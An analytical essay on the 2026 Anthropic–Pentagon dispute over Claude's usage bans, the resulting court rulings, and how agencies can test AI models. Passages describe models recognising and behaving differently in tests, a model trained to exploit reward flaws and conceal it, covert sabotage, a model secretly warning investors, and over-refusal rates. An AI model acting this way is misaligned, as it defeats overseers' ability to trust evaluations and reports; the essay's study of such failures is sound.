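American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn they began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for its whole workforce. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

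During the negotiations, the Pentagon made its demand a general policy. In a strategy memo of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. It also called for models without usage policies that might limit lawful military work.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the two bans in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it preferred.

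On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

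Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. He accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations.

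OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Amodei wrote in a memo to his staff that the "safety layer" OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon was "safety theater". The memo is weak evidence about what the contract allows, because he was describing a rival's deal to his own employees.

The Pentagon made the designation formal on 3 March. The next morning, Michael was still trading contract drafts with Amodei and wrote, "I think we are very close here". In April, despite the designation, the NSA began to deploy Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity skills, according to news reports that the court cites.

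### Why did two courts disagree?

The Pentagon had acted under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court on 9 March. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during a war.

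| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Result | Against the Pentagon | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it | The Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would not perform permitted tasks |
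| Effect | The designation under this law and the wider bans were unlawful | The Pentagon may remove Claude and keep contractors from using it in defence work |

In California, Judge Rita Lin examined what Anthropic could do to a model in military use. Michael had warned, in his memo justifying the designation, that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic produced evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. Lin concluded that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism.

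ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion for the majority in Washington. He noted that Anthropic admits to encoding restrictions in Claude, and wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design the model to refuse work that the Pentagon thought its contract allowed. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but considered them irrelevant because the law depended on what the company did, not why.

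Both accounts of the technology can be true, because a deployed model stays as it is but the next version may refuse more requests. This matters more under the January strategy, which calls for the newest models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release. A customer that replaces its models so often depends heavily on what the supplier puts into each one.

However, the Pentagon tests every new Claude model before approving it for use. If a new version refused to plan a supply route that the old one had planned, testers who tried the task would notice and could keep the old version. It would be harder for them to detect a model that appeared to comply but did the work badly on purpose. Lin found no basis in the record for believing that Anthropic would supply such a model.

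Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington partly over this difference between open and hidden limits. *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, an American news report copied on the Argentine website Formosa Deportiva, quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Her reading seems to fit the usual idea of a supply chain risk better, since a buyer can plan around a limit the seller has announced. The majority's reasonable reply is that an announced limit can still leave a commander without a working tool if buyer and seller disagree about what the limit covers.

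Neither court required the Pentagon to buy Claude, and Lin wrote that it was free to choose its supplier. So the cases are mainly about what the government may do to a company whose terms it rejects, and only indirectly about who should set a model's limits.

### The position in December 2026

On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

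Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast. There was no public sign of a decision by early December.

The Pentagon has maintained its position. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a blog's repost about a CNBC interview, quotes Michael on 20 November saying that Anthropic's models are "definitely" a risk and that the Pentagon does not use Claude for "war activities". He described the forbidden uses as "battlefield management" and "weapons development", which are much broader than the two bans in the court record. If the court record is right, he overstated the restrictions. The two sides may also have read the same terms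 differently, which would support the Pentagon's complaint that it could not predict what Claude would be allowed to do.

For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' defence work. The ruling in Washington does not bar other agencies from using Claude.

### Is slowness a greater risk than imperfect alignment?

Hegseth's claim in the January strategy memo that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment would still stand after any settlement with Anthropic. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) calls the memo the Pentagon's third AI-acceleration strategy in four years, which may explain some of the impatience. The memo requires officials to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute.

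Delaying the use of these models has risks. If an adversary's analysts can sort a day's intercepts in ten minutes and the Pentagon's need until evening, the Pentagon may learn about a brigade only after it has crossed the border. A commander would be unwise to wait for perfect alignment, because nobody knows how to demonstrate it.

But whether speed is worth the risk depends on the task. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model 60 days early brings one unit of benefit a day, or 60 in total. Skipping the extra tests carries a 5% chance of missing a serious fault. In a translation tool, the fault might do 500 units of harm, so the expected loss is 25 and the early release is worth it. In a system that helps to select targets, it might do 5,000 units of harm, so the expected loss is 250, about four times the benefit.

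Hegseth's sentence makes no such distinction between tasks. The public part of the memo also orders officials to measure the speed of deployment, how much people use the systems and their effect on missions, but its only measure of alignment is a benchmark for "model objectivity". An office that reports its speed every month but never reports its alignment will probably get faster, with little evidence of whether the added speed was worth any loss of alignment.

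The strategy is in some tension with the designation that followed. In January Hegseth told the armed forces to tolerate imperfect alignment. Less than two months later, Michael's memo warned of hidden biases, drift and behaviour that the military could not control. Those are also alignment problems, and they are just as serious when the supplier is on good terms with the Pentagon.

### Who should have the last word?

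The strongest reason to let elected government set the limits is that voters can remove it. Voters did not elect Amodei, and a company that can forbid one lawful use can forbid others. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes the practical case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier that the military depends on keeping control over lawful uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what will work. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that government lawyers made a similar argument in May, claiming that Anthropic might withdraw its technology at any time because of its "ideological" views.

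One detail from the negotiations supports them. Michael said that Anthropic had offered in December 2025 to consider exceptions to its two bans if the Pentagon called for permission in real time. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but calling a software company is a very poor way for an officer to settle the matter when a missile is on the way.

Requiring that uses be "lawful" is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, though. The government's own lawyers usually decide first what the law permits, often in secret, and a court may rule years later or never. The law can also be out of date. Following one person's movements, purchases and messages used to take a team of officers, which limited how many people an agency could follow. If a model can do the same for millions, a rule written when surveillance required those teams may permit far more than lawmakers expected. Congress could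 fix this, and legislation would be better than a contract clause, but the model is available before Congress has acted.

Anthropic's bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance have different justifications, which affects how long each should last. The company's main argument for the weapons ban was that Claude was not reliable enough. Tests could show whether a later model is reliable enough, and the ban should lapse if one passes. The objection to mass surveillance is mostly moral, and it becomes stronger as models become more capable.

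A developer can reasonably decline to sell its product for a use it thinks unsafe or wrong, as Thayer accepts. It has also seen its model fail in ways that a customer has not. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief by 17 former officials, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence. The officials argue that developers will stop building safeguards if they can be blacklisted for any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes. That may overstate the effect, since companies also build safeguards for their commercial customers. But the threat of blacklisting could well discourage them from telling the Pentagon about a weakness in a military product.

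A developer's refusal protects the public only if its competitors also refuse. The Pentagon had an agreement with OpenAI within hours, and Hegseth had already told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers. Limits meant to apply to every supplier have to come from law.

The remaining possibility is that the model itself refuses clearly unlawful orders, whoever gives them. Soldiers have this duty, and unlawful programmes have traditionally needed many people to cooperate, any of whom might object. If models replace those people, those objections disappear unless someone trains the models to raise them. Anthropic's constitution draws this comparison, saying that Claude should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

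The difficulty is that models make mistakes, and clearly unlawful orders are presumably rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of every million requests are clearly unlawful. A model refuses 95 of them, but also 0.5% of the lawful ones, which comes to about 5,000. Only

95 ÷ (95 + 5,000) ≈ 2%

of its refusals would be justified, and officers would soon regard them all as a nuisance. If the model wrongly refused only one lawful request in 10,000, about half of its refusals would be justified, and a supervisor would have good reason to look at each one. Refusal studies should therefore include unlawful requests alongside lawful ones and report both error rates.

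When a model refuses, it should say openly that it has stopped and why, and pass the request to someone other than the person who made it. It shouldn't secretly do the work badly or act on its own, as GPT-5.5 did in a simulation when it warned the founder's investors. An open refusal delays the agency if the model is wrong, but secret sabotage would leave officers relying on bad work.

This would suit the railway clerk's case. When the model finds that he may be an American citizen, it stops before writing the email and sends the request to the agency's lawyer. The lawyer can clear the request in a few minutes if the clerk merely shares a name with an American, and if he is American, the officer needs the lawyer's approval anyway.

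## How can an agency test a model before and after it relies on it?

An agency can estimate how often a model fails at a task by giving it many realistic cases with known answers. The estimate holds only for that kind of task, and only if the model behaves the same way in the test as in real use. Recent models can often tell the two apart, which makes a passed test weaker evidence. American law now requires the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to set standards for testing models, but the Pentagon has until January 2028 to finish its first assessments.

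### Why software testing falls short

A conventional program that controls access to secret reports follows written rules, such as "refuse if the officer lacks clearance". An engineer can read the rule, try one officer with clearance and one without, and be fairly confident about how the program will treat everyone else, because the same lines of code handle every officer. The method is not perfect. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. CNAS cites such incidents as the reason for decades of investment in testing, which has worked reasonably well for conventional software.

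A trained network uses the same parameters for every request and has no separate code for a task such as summarising reports on a brigade. Two requests that look alike to a person can produce different results. If a model summarises forty reports correctly, a tester can't infer that it would do so with the reports in another order. Testing a model is therefore like conducting a survey. The tester draws a sample of cases, counts the failures and estimates the failure rate.

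### What a useful test contains

For the brigade at the border, a tester could build files from real reports, plant a known problem in each, and check whether the model's summary deals with it. In one file, four of forty reports might describe empty trains. In another, three reports might all come from the railway clerk. A third might have no reports since Monday, a gap that a good summary has to mention.

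The agency should test the model on secret files, because the model's training text may include accounts of a famous crisis, and a model that does well on news articles may not do as well on cables. The agency should also keep the files from the supplier, which could otherwise train the next version on them, deliberately or by accident.

Known answers are harder to find for predictions. A single outcome can't show whether a 30% forecast was right, so the tester needs enough past forecasts to check the model's calibration.

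An agency also needs to run each file several times, because one good answer may be luck. In the nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, the models often changed their answers when asked the same question again.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a model completes 300 independent trials without a failure. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is the value of p for which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

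(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

An office that used the model for 4,000 summaries a month could therefore still get about 40 bad ones. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean trials, so the agency would need about 3,000 clean trials to bring it down to 0.1%.

This limit depends on the results being independent. If the tester ran 30 files ten times each, and the model got the same result on a given file every time, the 300 runs would contain only 30 independent results, and the limit would be about 9.5%. The tester can measure the model's consistency by repeating files, but needs more files to measure how well it handles different problems.

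The calculation is also valid only if the test files resemble the work. An adversary will try to create cases unlike the test files, and a planted trigger may never turn up in a random sample. An agency therefore needs testers who search for failures as well as a random sample that measures how common they are. It should report the two results separately, because a failure that took an expert three weeks to provoke is little evidence of how often the model fails in routine work.

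### When a model recognises the test

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured evaluation awareness, or how well models recognise a test. They showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 would be guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Given one random transcript of each kind, it would rate the one from a test as more test-like about 89% of the time. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

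These scores measure what a model can recognise when asked, so they are probably an upper limit on what it notices unprompted. The real transcripts also came from public chats and coding sessions, which are very unlike a file of graded reports. An intelligence file about an imminent invasion might seem more like a test to a model than most real work does. CNAS notes that there is little research on how military settings affect models' behaviour.

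Some models also indicate, without prompting, that they might be in a test. According to CNAS, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this more than 80% of the time on some tests of misalignment, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor, Sonnet 4.

The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of Sonnet 4.5's internal activity associated with evaluation awareness, the model misbehaved more often. The models in Chupilkin's study also became much less willing to start a war when the prompt announced a test of alignment. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that saying they are in a test has little effect on what reasoning models do. It also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.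 An agency would have to measure the effect in its own model, for instance by running the same files with and without obvious signs of a test.

The effect could be large. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and normally otherwise. After 300 clean trials, the limit on its failure rate in real work is

1% ÷ (1 − share of tests it recognised).

If the model recognised 80% of the tests, the limit rises from 1% to 5%. If it recognised all of them, the tests set no limit, and another 3,000 trials wouldn't help.

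Li and colleagues point out that a model may also behave badly because it has detected that it is in a simulation where its actions have no consequences. A failed test may therefore overstate the danger, although an agency would be unwise to assume so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would be unreliable.

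More realistic tests help somewhat. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to look more like real requests. For example, an exam question about a chemical became a message from someone who had just made it in a laboratory. Signs of awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11 tests, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

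### Reading a model's internal activity

Those researchers, who work at Anthropic, did not rely on the model to report its own suspicions. A network processes text as long lists of numbers called activations, and their method translates these into ordinary language. It uses two extra copies of the model. The first receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces

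‖h − ĥ‖²,

the squared distance between the original activation h and the rebuilt one ĥ. A description that leaves out something important leads to a poor reconstruction, so training favours informative descriptions. The finished systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports how often the descriptions showed signs that Claude was aware of being tested. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, such as deleting important files, these signs appeared 16% of the time. Claude never wrote that it suspected a test, so a tester who read only its answers would have missed them. The figure was 26% on a well-known set of programming problems and below 1% in ordinary conversations with users.

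The percentages are useful for comparing tests, but they don't measure what the model had recognised. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 points in each reply and counted the reply as showing awareness if at least one description mentioned a test, so a different sample would have given a different figure. On the blackmail test, the method found awareness less often than the model stated it in writing, apparently because the 50 points missed the relevant passage.

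The method can also help find a hidden objective. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. An AI agent then investigated the model without seeing its training data. With the descriptions, it found the underlying motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% using other tools alone. Most attempts still failed. An agency could repeat the investigation, but unlike the researchers, it would have no known answer to check the resulting theories against.

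More basically, the descriptions can be false. They make incorrect claims about the text at a substantial rate, for example by naming a historical source that the text never mentioned. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at several points are more reliable than those that appear only once. Claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check than claims about the text, so Anthropic looks for confirmation by other methods before fully trusting claims about reasoning. The method also takes too much computation to apply to every word of a long transcript.

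If a model left the four reports of empty trains out of its summary, and the descriptions repeatedly mentioned avoiding contradictions, the agency would have good reason to test the model on other files with conflicting reports. This evidence wouldn't prove that the model had learnt to prefer tidy summaries. The agency would also need access to the model's activations, which a supplier may not provide.

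Graves values this kind of inspection as a second source of evidence, because a model could start writing its reasoning to look good to whoever monitors it. CNAS warns that if government buyers reject models whose written reasoning reveals misconduct, developers may train the models to stop writing it down, which could hide the problem without fixing it. A buyer should treat such reasoning as useful evidence and ask what the developer did about the cause of the misconduct.

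### Testing on live work

An agency can avoid most of the problem of evaluation awareness by checking a model on real work. Before it relies on a new model, it can run the model in the background for a month on the same files its analysts are using, without showing them the model's output. Nothing in the files marks them as a test. Once the analysts have finished their papers, a reviewer can compare the papers with the model's output, although the analysts may have made mistakes too.

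Once the model is in use, the agency can pick some of its summaries at random and have someone read every report behind them. If checking a summary of forty reports takes 200 minutes, 300 checks would take 1,000 hours. The agency could reserve the full check for work that affects important decisions and use a quicker one for the rest. With Claude Gov, at least, it could not leave the checking to the supplier, because Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks that model.

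Live checks find common faults in current work, but they can't show how the model would behave in a crisis that hasn't happened. The agency still needs the prepared files to test that, and to compare a new version with an old one. The model can work through 300 files in an afternoon, and most of the work is in marking the answers. Speed matters because the Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of their public release. The agency would then use a model that passed and revet it periodically, as Graves proposes.

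### What American law requires

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, contains three sections on testing and governing AI. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has unofficial copies of all three: *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) and *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*.

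| Section | Who must act | What they must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1533 | The Pentagon | Set up a team to oversee the assessment of AI models | 1 June 2026 |
| | | Finish a standard framework for assessing models | 1 June 2027 |
| | | Assess every "major" AI system with it | 1 January 2028 |
| 1535 | The Pentagon | Set up a committee of senior officials on advanced AI | 1 April 2026 |
| | | Report to Congress, with a public unclassified part | 31 January 2027 |
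| 6603 | The intelligence agencies' chief AI officer, or another officer the director of national intelligence chooses | Set standards for testing models in proportion to risk, and for secure computers on which to test them before purchase | None in the section |

The framework under section 1533 must cover performance, testing procedures, security, ethical principles, records of how developers built a model, and how often to validate it. Congress set no minimum scores. That is sensible because scores written into law would soon be out of date, but it leaves the Pentagon to decide what counts as a pass.

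The definition of a "major" system covers only systems with at least 500 users a year in the department, and it excludes those used solely for research or testing. In *The NDAA*, an analysis for the legal research group LawAI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) warn that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users. The compulsory assessments might therefore miss a model that helps 40 analysts warn of attacks, even if they cover a system that helps 600 clerks with personnel records.

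Section 6603 extends the intelligence agencies' AI policies, as far as possible, to commercial models on classified computers. It lists safety, lawfulness and trustworthiness among the qualities to test. Its examples of common uses are translation, object detection and object recognition, which all produce answers a tester can mark. These are only examples, so the standards could also cover drafting an assessment, which is much harder to mark.

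It is hard to tell how much of this the government has done. Basumallik and colleagues found no public evidence by 30 June 2026 that the Pentagon had set up the steering committee, though the law doesn't require an announcement. They also don't report whether the assessment team met its deadline. Senator Jim Banks had asked in March for a briefing on the committee. The office whose head leads the assessment team is now called the Super Intelligence Office, but Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that its mission has not changed.

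Unless the team writing the assessment framework finishes early, the Pentagon will have adopted several more models before it has a standard way to assess them. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October, to revise their procedures so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. The framework is due eight months after that deadline, and Basumallik and colleagues say it is unclear how officials will coordinate the two.

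A comparable British proposal is the accreditation scheme that Hughes and colleagues recommended.

### Which failures would each proposal catch?

CNAS makes most of the main proposals for going further, and McMahon recommended in 2024 that the government amend ICD 203 for work with AI. Each proposal addresses a different kind of failure.

| Proposal | A failure it could catch | A failure it could miss |
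|---|---|---|
| Realistic test environments | A model that drops awkward reports from files like the agency's own | Behaviour that needs a rare trigger, or disappears when the model recognises a test |
| Exercises that assume the model is misaligned | An access rule that would let a model email part of a secret file to an outsider | A misleading summary that breaks no rule |
| Independent evaluators | A flaw in the developer's own tests | A fault that appears only in secret work they cannot see |
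| Verifiable training records | Poisoned documents, or rewards for the wrong behaviour | A wrong objective learnt from sound data |
| Two or more suppliers | A fault in one company's model | An error that both models share |
| A revised ICD 203 | A paper that hides how much it relied on a model | A model's omission that the analyst hasn't noticed |

CNAS compares realistic test environments to the ranges where cyber units practise. Using an agency's own systems and old files would make it harder for a model to recognise a test, and would show whether results from unclassified tests carry over. Section 1534 of the same act creates a task force on isolated computing environments for AI, but its purposes include training staff and developing tools as well as testing. I would put realistic environments first among these proposals, because the other tests are much less useful if the tasks look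 nothing like the work.

In an exercise that assumes misalignment, people play a model that is working against the agency. They get the access the model would have, such as an email account, and look for ways to do harm without setting off the safeguards. The result doesn't depend on how a model behaves when it recognises a test. But the players can test only the attacks they think of, and the safeguards may not protect against a summary that leaves out relevant reports.

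Independent evaluators have less reason than a developer to approve a model. The evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment was informative in refusing, because a reassuring score would have meant little. CNAS wants several such organisations, because each will miss things that others catch. The companies that signed September's White House accord promised audits by an external firm, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, but the accord is voluntary. For intelligence work, some evaluators would also need clearances, because without them they could test only the commercial version of a model.

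Verifiable training records would use cryptography to let an outsider confirm a developer's claims about how it trained a model, ideally without revealing trade secrets. They would be most useful after a failure, when an agency needs to know whether an adversary planted the behaviour. A record can prove which documents were used in training, but someone still has to recognise the harmful ones, which might number only 250. It also can't show what the model learnt from the harmless ones. For example, the agent that learnt to run right instead of finding the coin did so even though nobody had tampered with its training data.

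CNAS suggests buying from at least two independent developers, so that one model can check another and a single fault doesn't affect everything. The Pentagon already has part of this, since officials announced on 31 August that they had added Grok and ChatGPT to a portal that offered Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). But having three models on one platform doesn't mean that anyone compares their answers, and leading models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. A second supplier protects better against one company's hidden fault, or against losing access to its model, than against ordinary errors.

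These measures need people who understand them. CNAS therefore recommends that agencies hire alignment specialists, that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation add alignment to its work, and that officials clear outside experts in advance so they can help in emergencies. It also recommends federal funding for alignment research that companies have little commercial reason to do.

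A revised ICD 203 would apply to the finished paper rather than the model. The directive already requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, data and methods, which arguably covers a model, but it could be more specific. For example, if an analyst relied on a model to select reports, her paper might have to state which version she used, how often that version omitted important reports in tests, and whether anyone had read the reports it left out. She could provide the omission rate only if her agency had run the tests, but she could already provide the other two details today.
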